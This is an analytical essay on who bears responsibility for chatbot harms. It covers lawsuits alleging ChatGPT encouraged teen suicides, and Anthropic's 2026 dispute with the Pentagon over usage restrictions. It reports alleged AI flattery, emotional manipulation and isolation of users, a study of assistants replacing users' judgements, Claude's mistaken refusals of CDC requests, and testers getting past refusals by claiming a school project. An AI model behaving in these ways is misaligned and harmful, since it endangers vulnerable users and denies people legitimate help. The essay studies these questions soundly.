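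Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people care about things and separate values from tastes, fads and addictions. When a user asks about her health, for instance, an assistant might work out that she wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. They describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations so far. Heitzig is a co-author, but he and Potham write elsewhere that an approach based on values seems to need even stronger assumptions about how well an AI system understands the world.

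The proposed line between values and tastes resembles Cohen's line between judgemental and brute tastes, and it is just as hard to draw. A man who loves claret may think of it as a pleasure, a craft worth understanding or a bond with his late father. Edelman and colleagues say their models would limit what can count as a value while leaving people to decide which values to hold. But the researchers describe legitimate values as ones most people would recognise, which might exclude building a temple to an obscure god.

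If a personal assistant makes this mistake, the temple builder can correct it or stop using it. But Edelman and colleagues also want markets and regulators to use such models, and he cannot opt out of markets or regulation. An official who used a model to decide whether his temple reflected a value or a fad would be doing much the same job as the committee that judged his theology.

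## Lawsuits over chatbots and the defence that the user misused them

The temple builder knows what he wants before he turns to an assistant, so he can tell when it has misunderstood him. Several bereaved families say that their relatives were not in that position when they talked to OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. In the best-known case, OpenAI has answered that the user misused the product. This resembles Rawls's reply to the wine lover, because it holds the person who used the means, rather than the party that supplied them, responsible for the result.

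### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died by suicide in the spring of 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from his loved ones, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They say he first used it for schoolwork and it became his "closest confidant" (Fortune, 2025). PC Gamer reports that they also allege it told him his thoughts were valid instead of raising the alarm, and later gave him information about methods.

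OpenAI disputes this account. In its answer of 25 November 2025, it called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats showed it "was not caused by ChatGPT" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). It said the teenager had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also attributed the harm, in whole or in part, to his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". PolitiFact reports that OpenAI also pointed to its terms, which prohibit using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

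The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded that OpenAI was arguing that Adam broke its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025). OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats that needed more context, and that it had given the court the transcripts under seal.

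OpenAI's arguments don't all depend on misuse. If Adam would have died without ChatGPT, the company did not cause his death, however he used the product. If ChatGPT did contribute, OpenAI can cite the 100 referrals as evidence that the product also steered him towards help. Only the misuse argument would make Adam, rather than OpenAI, responsible for what the product contributed. A defendant may make all these arguments at once, so OpenAI can plead misuse without conceding that the chatbot did any harm.

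A California court order of February 2026, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the case among those to be heard together. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises the eight cases that the plaintiffs described in their motion for that order. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48. Three of the five were adults, so a defence that fails for children would still matter in most of the cases involving a death.

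In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group of suits had grown to 33 by 1 December. They are still pending. A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues that it is a service and so falls outside the stricter rules of product liability. The families reply that the company's design choices, such as putting emotional intimacy before safety, are product defects.

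### The suits by the states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight separate suits, using the same outside lawyers and much of the same text. Bernard and Hendrix explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the main allegation is deception. The eight states say that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not, and that it rated its app suitable for children aged 12 or 13 and over.

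The harms they allege include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitations of human emotion to make users dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. OpenAI responded that it has built industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. Oregon brought its own suit on 17 November, asking for stronger safeguards and at least $2 billion, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

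The misuse defence is weaker for OpenAI here. A company that tells parents a product is safe when it knows otherwise has misled them, however their children use it. Misleading them also weakens any later appeal to their responsibility. Rawls could expect the wine lover to adjust his tastes because the wine lover knew, or could have known, how much income he would have. A mother who lets her son use an app because the company says it suits his age has had no comparable warning.

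### Children and people in crisis

Rawls's argument is too narrow to support the misuse defence. He used it to explain why the bean eater need not pay for the wine lover's claret. The Raines are asking a company to answer for what they say its product did to Adam, rather than asking their fellow citizens to pay for something he wanted, and a fair division of means doesn't settle such a claim. Still, both arguments hold a person responsible for his ends, which is fair only if he can form and revise them. The first of Rawls's three assumptions is that people can do this.

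Children have this ability only in part. Rawls held adults responsible even for tastes they acquired in childhood, but this demand applies to the man from the château as an adult, not as a boy of twelve whose parents serve him claret. Roemer's age of consent, perhaps 16, would excuse the boy altogether.

Adam Raine was 16. We expect sixteen-year-olds to hand in their homework and not to steal, but it is harder for them to recognise that a conversation has become dangerous to them and end it. Parents usually take responsibility where their children can't, and OpenAI could say that parents should know what their children are using. But parents need the means to find out, and OpenAI did not introduce parental controls until September 2025, after Adam had died and his parents had sued.

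Adults can also temporarily lose the ability to revise their aims. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports that a Californian with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Rawls's first assumption is false of people while they are delusional.

If care is the right response to such failures, as Norman Daniels proposed, OpenAI's appeal to its terms of use is weak. A rule against using a chatbot for self-harm can guide a person who is thinking clearly, but a person in crisis may be unable to follow it, or may follow it by telling nobody, which would be worse. The 100 referrals are a much better argument, because Daniels would recommend sending someone to people who can help. Their weight depends on the rest of the chats, though, and they count for less if the parents are right that ChatGPT also drew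 their son away from his family, since that would have undermined the advice to seek help.

The claim that such use was unforeseeable is also doubtful. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, recall that Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the therapist chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, was disturbed that even brief exposure to a simple program could induce delusional thinking in normal people. They also observe that companies set few usage policies for free chatbots and that those policies are hard to enforce.

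In August 2025 researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate reported posing as 13-year-olds to test ChatGPT. It typically warned them against risky behaviour, but gave detailed answers once they said that these were for a presentation or a school project. Their report came out after Adam's death, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI knew in the spring. But by November the company was saying that it trained ChatGPT to recognise signs of distress and guide people towards help, so it evidently expected some users to be in distress.

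### Aims that form in the conversation

The misuse defence assumes that people use a chatbot for aims they already had. A father disputes this in one of the newer suits. His son, Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died in April 2026 aged 15, began using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The father alleges that when Mathias mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, the chatbot took on the role of a philosophy mentor and introduced dark ideas about existence that the boy had not asked for. He says the words "eudaimonia" (a Greek term for living well) and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. He also alleges that when Mathias later expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone.

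These are allegations, and a count of words doesn't show what caused a death. Mathias might have met the same ideas in his book. If a chatbot did give a user his aim, OpenAI could still cite Rawls's view that people are responsible for their ends even when they did not choose where those ends came from. But Rawls said this to protect the bean eater, who had nothing to do with the wine lover's upbringing, and not the parents who served claret to a twelve-year-old. A company whose product helped to form an aim is in the parents' position, so it can't excuse itself by saying that the aim now belongs to the user.

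How far this argument reaches depends on how often chatbots shape people's aims. *Who's in Charge?* offers the largest set of figures. Its four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The models flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over value judgements or important personal decisions. They also flagged signs that harm had followed, such as a user saying that a message she had sent "wasn't me".

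| What the conversation could do | Severe cases, share of all conversations | Signs that it had happened, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Replace the user's value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.076% | none found |
| Replace the user's decisions or actions | between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

In a severe case of replaced value judgement, a user says that she trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance. Milder cases were more common. The researchers analysed 7,883 conversations in which users handed over value judgements to a moderate or severe degree (about 0.5 percent of the full sample) and 13,172 in which they handed over decisions or actions (about 0.9 percent). The rate for all three kinds together was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 percent in software development, which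 made up roughly 40 percent of use.

Users who handed over value judgements nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and they rarely pushed back. This gives the defence some support, since choosing to ask for advice is an exercise of judgement. A woman who asks a friend whether to leave her husband has not given up her ends. But the assistant often went further than a careful friend would, calling partners toxic or narcissistic and telling users what to do about them. Most users who had come to believe something false still believed it at the end of the conversation, and they could hardly take responsibility for correcting a mistake they had not noticed.

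The study measured how often such conversations occurred on one service in one week, but it can't show that Claude changed what anybody valued, because the researchers had no comparison group and looked at each conversation separately. The absence of confirmed cases in the second row is weak evidence of safety, since the method detects a distorted value judgement only if the user recognises it and says so before the conversation ends. The rates may also differ for ChatGPT, which has different users and behaves differently.

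In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested in an experiment with 3,160 people whether a chatbot could change users' opinions. For eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved their opinions by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

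The result counts against the fear that an assistant can change people's politics through everyday use without their noticing. It has much less bearing on the Habib case, because a view on economic policy is not a final aim, and someone can change it while the rest of her life stays the same. An average effect of 1 point is also compatible with a large effect on a few people, and the lawsuits concern a few people among hundreds of millions of users.

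The larger figure is also hard to interpret. Rawls wanted citizens to be able to revise their ends, and people often do this after hearing an argument. If a woman knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade her, weighs what it says and changes her mind, her new view is as much her own as one she took from a newspaper. So strong persuasion does not by itself remove a person's responsibility. It would if the person could not weigh the arguments, which may be true of a 15-year-old boy with a chatbot mentor that will discuss the subject at any hour and for as long as he likes.

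### What can be said for the defence

Most people who use chatbots are adults who are not in crisis, and the defence protects their freedom to have conversations they value, including ones about death and suicide. A nurse may want to know how colleagues talk to dying patients. A novelist may be writing about a suicide, and a widow may want to talk about her husband's suicide. If a supplier were liable for whatever any user did after such a conversation, its safest course would be to refuse all such conversations. It would then treat adults much as Rawls said his critics treated the wine lover, as passive carriers of desires who can't be trusted with their own aims.

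A supplier that tried to protect only vulnerable users would have to identify them. *Who's in Charge?* found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and estimates that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 of these. If a detector caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 2 percent of the others, it would flag 270,000 conversations correctly and nearly 2 million wrongly, and miss 30,000. More than seven in eight flagged conversations would be false alarms.

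How serious these errors are depends on what the chatbot or the company does next. If the chatbot only mentions a helpline, 2 million people a day read a sentence they did not need, but the same error rate would be intolerable if the company alerted the police or cut the user off.

Detection also requires someone or something to read what users write. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent. The Habib suit, by contrast, faults OpenAI for alerting nobody. A company could satisfy both with automatic checks and tight limits on human review, but people confide in chatbots partly because they think nobody is listening, and some would stop if their conversations were checked.

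OpenAI has tried to leave part of this choice to users. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact to be notified when the user may need support. This fits Rawls's picture of a citizen well, because the user decides in advance, while she can, who should step in if she later can't. But the feature doesn't help people who have nobody to name. *Who's in Charge?* found that about a quarter of users who relied heavily on Claude had little or no human support left. The paper generally favours assistants that strengthen people's control over their lives, but it accepts that immediate safety should come first in an acute crisis.

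The freedom of adults is a good reason not to ban a subject or watch every user, but a poor reason to build a chatbot that flatters people or presents itself as their only friend, as several suits allege. A company could stop doing that for everyone without finding out who is vulnerable or refusing the nurse or the novelist. Some adults would miss the flattery, and *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with the potential to disempower them. But ratings measure how pleased people are, and Rawls did not think a fair arrangement had to please everyone.

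### What the law lets a supplier argue

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025 and in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law still allows other defences, including arguments about causation and foreseeability and evidence that other people were at fault. In its answer in the Raine case, OpenAI argues that the user misused the chatbot, so the law does not bar its defence.

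The European Union's new Product Liability Directive goes further. It treats software as a product, including software used over the internet, so the argument that a chatbot is only a service would be much less likely to succeed there. Injured people can claim for medically recognised psychological damage as well as physical injury, and relatives can claim after a death. The directive applies, through member states' national laws, to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026.

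Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider its reasonably foreseeable uses, which, according to the preamble, include misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the foreseeable behaviour of children. A supplier also can't use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so terms of use that forbid talk of self-harm would not in themselves be a defence.

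Suppliers still have several arguments. The claimant must prove a defect, an injury and a link between them, although a court may presume the defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, which could include chat records. A company may be able to argue that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. According to the preamble, information such as the content of e-books is not a product, and a supplier might say the same of a chatbot's words. The claimant would answer that, unlike an e-book's content, those words were composed by the software for one particular reader. Courts have not yet settled the question.

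A court may also reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. This is a more limited form of the misuse defence, because the court can take into account both the supplier's defect and the user's conduct, much as Arneson thought that society and the individual can both be responsible. But a person is at fault only if they could reasonably have acted differently. Before deciding how much of a death to attribute to a boy of 16, a judge would have to determine what the boy could have done about his own state of mind, and neither law specifies how to do so.

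## Anthropic, the Pentagon and who decides what an AI is used for

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is that the user was responsible for how he used its product. In a 2026 dispute with the US Department of Defense, Anthropic took nearly the opposite position and refused to leave two uses of Claude to the customer's judgement. The chatbot suits are mostly about harm to users, but an army that uses Claude can injure people who never chose to deal with the army or with Anthropic.

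### What each side wanted

The main facts are undisputed. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These bans were only terms in a contract. Once Anthropic has delivered a model to the Pentagon, it cannot alter the model, switch it off or see what people ask it.

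Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each restriction. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. He also thought AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. The company added that giving up the restrictions would contradict its deeply held values. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

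Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense (the administration calls him Secretary of War), replied that the armed forces must be able to use the model for every lawful purpose. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, one of his under secretaries, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to depart from a restriction. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. He feared that such a company might make its software stop working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation.

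A Pentagon spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement (quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Even if the department wants neither, someone would have to decide what the two restrictions covered. Analysts might lawfully buy the location records of a million phones and ask Claude which of the owners attended a protest. An officer might approve an area for attack and let a drone pick the targets inside it. Two honest people could disagree about whether these are mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, so it matters a great deal whether the supplier or the customer decides.

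On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. He also mentioned the Defense Production Act, which he might use to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

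### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged him in two courts. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on 27 August, but a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it on 25 September.

| | District court, August | Appeals court, September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Supply chain security act of 2018 |
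| Risk that the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Lack of notice beforehand | Violated due process | Harmless, since Anthropic had a hearing afterwards |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

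Judge Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers. But she found no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and noted that the government had largely backed away from that claim. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, leaving only its statement that it could not trust the company. She thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying Claude, and on 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

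Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington, did not dispute Anthropic's good intentions, but Bot Mutiny reports that he held them irrelevant under the 2018 law. Anthropic shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the Pentagon needs new versions, so the company's inability to change old ones is little reassurance. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

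Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of surrounding words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception and subversion, but not a contractor who openly enforces a restriction. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. Every developer trains its models to do some things and not others, so the majority's definition could cover every developer. The majority could answer that the Pentagon has reason to worry only when a supplier refuses its terms, but Henderson was concerned that any supplier would then have to agree or risk the label.

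The rulings conflict less over the law than the table might suggest, because the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower definition in the older law. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, and there is evidence for both views. Hegseth's ultimatum made the designation depend on whether Anthropic accepted a term, which supports the majority. But Michael's memorandum, written to justify the designation, also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as raising the risk.

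Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) distinguishes a refusal from the words used to explain it by comparing Anthropic with a seller of animal traps who objects to some uses of them. The law protects the seller's explanation, but the refusal itself is not speech. The post adds that the comparison might fail for a language model, which is in a sense made out of expression.

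The September ruling was still in force in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's decision, which also blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors.

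### Injuring other people

The courts had to decide what the Pentagon may do to a supplier that refuses, but not whether a supplier that agrees would share responsibility for what happens next. Rawls's division of responsibility does not settle that second question either, although it may seem to imply that the supplier would not. It covers only the cost of a person's own permissible ends, such as the wine lover's claret, and not responsibility for harm to others, such as the injuries he causes if he drives home drunk and hits someone.

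The legal philosopher Ripstein (2004) argues in *The Division of Responsibility and the Law of Tort* that the division cannot work unless private people also have duties to each other. (Tort law lets people sue those who wrongfully injure them.)

1. If society has given everyone a fair share of means, each person is responsible for what they make of their own life.
2. A share is really mine only if other people may not damage it, or use it for their purposes without my consent. The same goes for my body.
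3. If my neighbour may burn down my house while pursuing his own project, and leave me with the loss, then how my life goes depends on his project. It makes no sense to hold me responsible for it.
4. He has also pursued his aims with more than his fair share, because part of the cost has fallen on me.
5. So each of us must avoid injuring the others, and answer for the injuries we wrongfully cause.

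The fourth step connects the argument to the wine lover. If he took the bean eater's income to buy claret, he would be making someone else pay for his ends. A man who burns down a house and leaves the owner with the bill does the same thing. On Ripstein's view, the rule that people must bear the cost of their own ends therefore supports liability for injuring others, and nobody can use it to escape that liability.

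Suppliers are private parties too, so they have these duties just as their customers do. One party's responsibility does not cancel another's. If a garage fits bad brakes and the driver speeds, a pedestrian hit by the car may have a complaint against both, and the garage cannot answer her complaint by blaming the driver.

Ripstein's argument does not show how much care a supplier must take. American lawyers have long debated whether people should pay only for injuries they cause through carelessness, or for all the injuries typical of their business. Gregory Keating used Rawls's method to defend the second rule. When lorries carry petrol, a few people will be burned however careful the drivers are. Keating argued that free and equal people would want the business to compensate them, since everyone else benefits from the petrol. Ripstein objects that people choosing rules to protect their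 own lives would care just as much about a gash they got through their own clumsiness as about one someone else caused. They would therefore choose insurance against every accident, and would never reach the idea that one person has wronged another.

Tort law limits what private people owe each other by generally distinguishing between injuring someone and failing to help. Ripstein gives the example of a person who carelessly destroys the bridge to an island. The owner of the bridge can sue, but an islander who misses her medicine as a result can't, because the person owed her no legal duty. A supplier might claim that it likewise owes no duty to people its customers injure. The claim is plausible for a company that sells paper to the army, but much weaker for one whose model selects the army's targets.

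The two largest developers of chatbots already treat a risk to the user differently from a risk to others. In its January 2026 constitution for its general-access Claude models, Anthropic tells the model to weigh a user's welfare against their autonomy when a legal activity endangers only them, and generally to favour their autonomy. When other people could suffer, the model must also consider how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the model would cause it directly or only through someone else's free choice. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, combine a principle of maximising users' freedom with one of minimising harm. These documents guide the models' behaviour, but they can't settle what the companies owe to people who never agreed to them.

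### What the supplier knows and intends

Suppose a shop sells 100,000 kitchen knives a year, and its owner knows from crime statistics that somebody will probably commit a stabbing with one of them. He does nothing wrong by continuing to sell knives. But if a customer says he wants a knife to stab his brother, the owner must refuse, even though this sale too would lead to one stabbing at most. He knows what this buyer intends, which he did not know about the others, so selling him the knife would be helping with a particular crime.

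The US Supreme Court relied on a similar distinction in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the attackers, arguing that the companies had known for years that the group used their services and had done too little to remove it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group's supporters much like any other users, and the family had not shown that the companies consciously took part in the attack.

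The makers of general-purpose models can often say something similar. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, notes that questions about responsibility for earlier AI systems often concerned a well-defined task, such as medical diagnosis or driving. A company that sells a diagnostic tool knows what doctors will do with it, while one that sells a chatbot knows only that its customers will do almost everything with it, some of it bad. But unlike a knife, a chatbot composes a new answer to each request, and the request may reveal what the user is planning.

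Users can also lie. A man who wants to poison his wife may say that he is a nurse and ask which doses are dangerous. If his story is plausible and nurses often need the answer, most of the responsibility for the poisoning moves from the supplier to him, because he deliberately hid the purpose that would have given the supplier a reason to refuse. The supplier may keep some responsibility, since it knows that people tell such stories. It can reasonably answer when one in fifty of these stories is false if the information is in any nursing handbook, but even one in a million would be too many if the information would let someone start an epidemic.

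Anthropic's position lay between the two knife sales. Nobody told the company about a plan to spy on Americans, and Parnell denied that there was one. But the Pentagon wanted permission that would cover the disputed uses if they were lawful, and Anthropic believed that some of them were. The company would also be unable to see how the model was used after delivery. A company that runs its own chatbot can refuse a request when it arrives, but Anthropic had to make most of its decisions in advance, through training, testing and the contract. If it had kept the restrictions and the Pentagon had broken them, nearly all the blame would have fallen on the Pentagon. Anthropic would have taken on more of the blame by agreeing to all lawful uses, because it had said in writing that it thought two of these uses unsafe.

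A supplier's intentions matter as well as its knowledge. If Anthropic trained a model specifically to choose targets, it could hardly say that autonomous warfare was only the customer's purpose, even though the army would still give the orders.

### A company as judge of ends

A supplier that takes this seriously will ask what its customers are doing, and the more it asks, the more it resembles the committee that would have ruled on the temple builder's theology. Rawls wanted to keep officials from judging people's ends. He would have gained little if a few companies judged them instead, especially since citizens can vote officials out. Trump and Hegseth made this complaint about Anthropic, and Hegseth wrote that the President and the American people would decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives".

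Thayer (2026) puts the case more calmly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute. He agrees that national security should not end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a supplier that sells the armed forces something they depend on and then keeps control over their lawful use of it. An officer planning a rescue needs to know that the software will work, and can't wait while someone at the company decides whether the mission falls under an exception.

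A supplier may also misjudge which uses are legitimate. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and Judge Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. But a private user with an equally good reason can't usually get a company to adjust its model for her. When one assistant serves millions of people, such mistakes by its maker affect all of them.

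Both of Anthropic's restrictions could be described as judgements of ends, but the reasons behind them differ. A manufacturer that limits a lift to eight people is judging what the lift can carry, not where the passengers are going. Amodei mostly made the same kind of argument about autonomous warfare, saying that Claude could not do it reliably. The Pentagon could reply that it tests models for itself and knows more about war. That would be a good reply if only soldiers who had accepted the risk could be hurt. But a faulty weapon might also kill people by mistake who never accepted that risk, so the manufacturer has its own reason to insist on the limit.

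The argument about surveillance was more political. Amodei thought that the law had fallen behind the technology, and he may well have been right, but in a democracy legislators should be the ones to update it. Rawls would at least not have seen Amodei's objection as judging a way of life. He excluded ends that conflict with justice, and his theory gives priority to liberties such as freedom from unreasonable searches. Still, someone has to decide which programmes violate that freedom. If a company refuses whenever it disagrees with Congress or the courts about this, it substitutes its own view for theirs, at least for its own product.

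How much power this gives Anthropic depends on whether the customer can go elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of whom had raised such concerns. If that was true, Anthropic could withhold its own help but could not stop a military operation, and "veto" was the wrong word. The word would fit better if every leading developer insisted on the same terms, because a few companies acting together could then decide what the elected government may do with the world's most capable software. This is plausible, since the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's list of filings in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* includes a brief supporting Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities.

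The Pentagon isn't quite like the temple builder, either, because a government department has no conception of the good. It acts on behalf of citizens, and its claim to cooperation rests on their authority. Ripstein's account makes this a strong claim. He holds that the state may do things to people that they may not do to each other, and he allows that it could force a citizen to build a dike against a flood or fight an invader. On this view, a company might have to supply a model for national defence even though it could refuse a private customer.

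But Ripstein means that the state may require people to do their fair share for a public purpose. Compelling Anthropic to supply Claude would at least have been that sort of demand. The designation excluded the company rather than requiring it to contribute, and Hegseth's original order went further, telling contractors to stop dealing with it even on unrelated work. People who dislike executives having unchecked power have reason to dislike this too. On the other side, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, weighing "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the difficulty of managing from a courtroom how the Pentagon obtains vital technology during a war.

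A supplier's limits are easier to accept when they are a short list of forbidden uses, published in advance and the same for all customers of a kind, because an officer then knows what he can rely on and can buy from someone else. A right to approve exceptions by telephone gives the supplier a say in each operation as it happens. Michael said that Anthropic had asked for such a right, while Amodei said that it had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. Judge Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond the usage restrictions themselves.

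### Three things a supplier may be disclaiming

A company that says it only provides the tool may mean that it does not judge its customers' ends, that it should not have to pay for what they do, or that it has no responsibility at all. People often slide between these claims, but the arguments for them are different.

Rawls's reasons give some support to a policy of not judging between people's ends, as long as people can pursue those ends without wronging anyone. A supplier can therefore refuse to help with a poisoning without taking a position on the good life.

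Even a perfectly neutral supplier may have to pay compensation. The company that delivers petrol doesn't ask where motorists are driving, and Keating would still make it compensate the people its lorries burn. To show that it should not be liable, a supplier needs other arguments, for example that it could not have known, that the customer's own decision caused the injury, or that the threat of lawsuits would drive useful products off the market. These arguments succeed in some cases and fail in others, largely regardless of whether the supplier was neutral about ends.

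The law also leaves out many of the duties people owe one another. A man who walks past a drowning child may not be liable to her parents under American law, but almost everyone would say he did wrong. Ripstein, who defends the absence of a legal duty to rescue, grants that there may be no moral difference between an easy rescue and a minor precaution. So a developer that wins its case and owes the plaintiff no damages may still have had a duty to test its model, to tell customers how often it fails, and to stop helping a particular customer once it learned what that customer was doing.

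If the Pentagon uses a model and an innocent person dies, the officers who gave the order are the first to answer for it, and a court might well hold that the supplier owes the family nothing. But the supplier would still be responsible for what it told those officers about the model. If it had known that the model often mistook ambulances for troop carriers and hadn't told them, it couldn't defend itself by saying that they chose the target.
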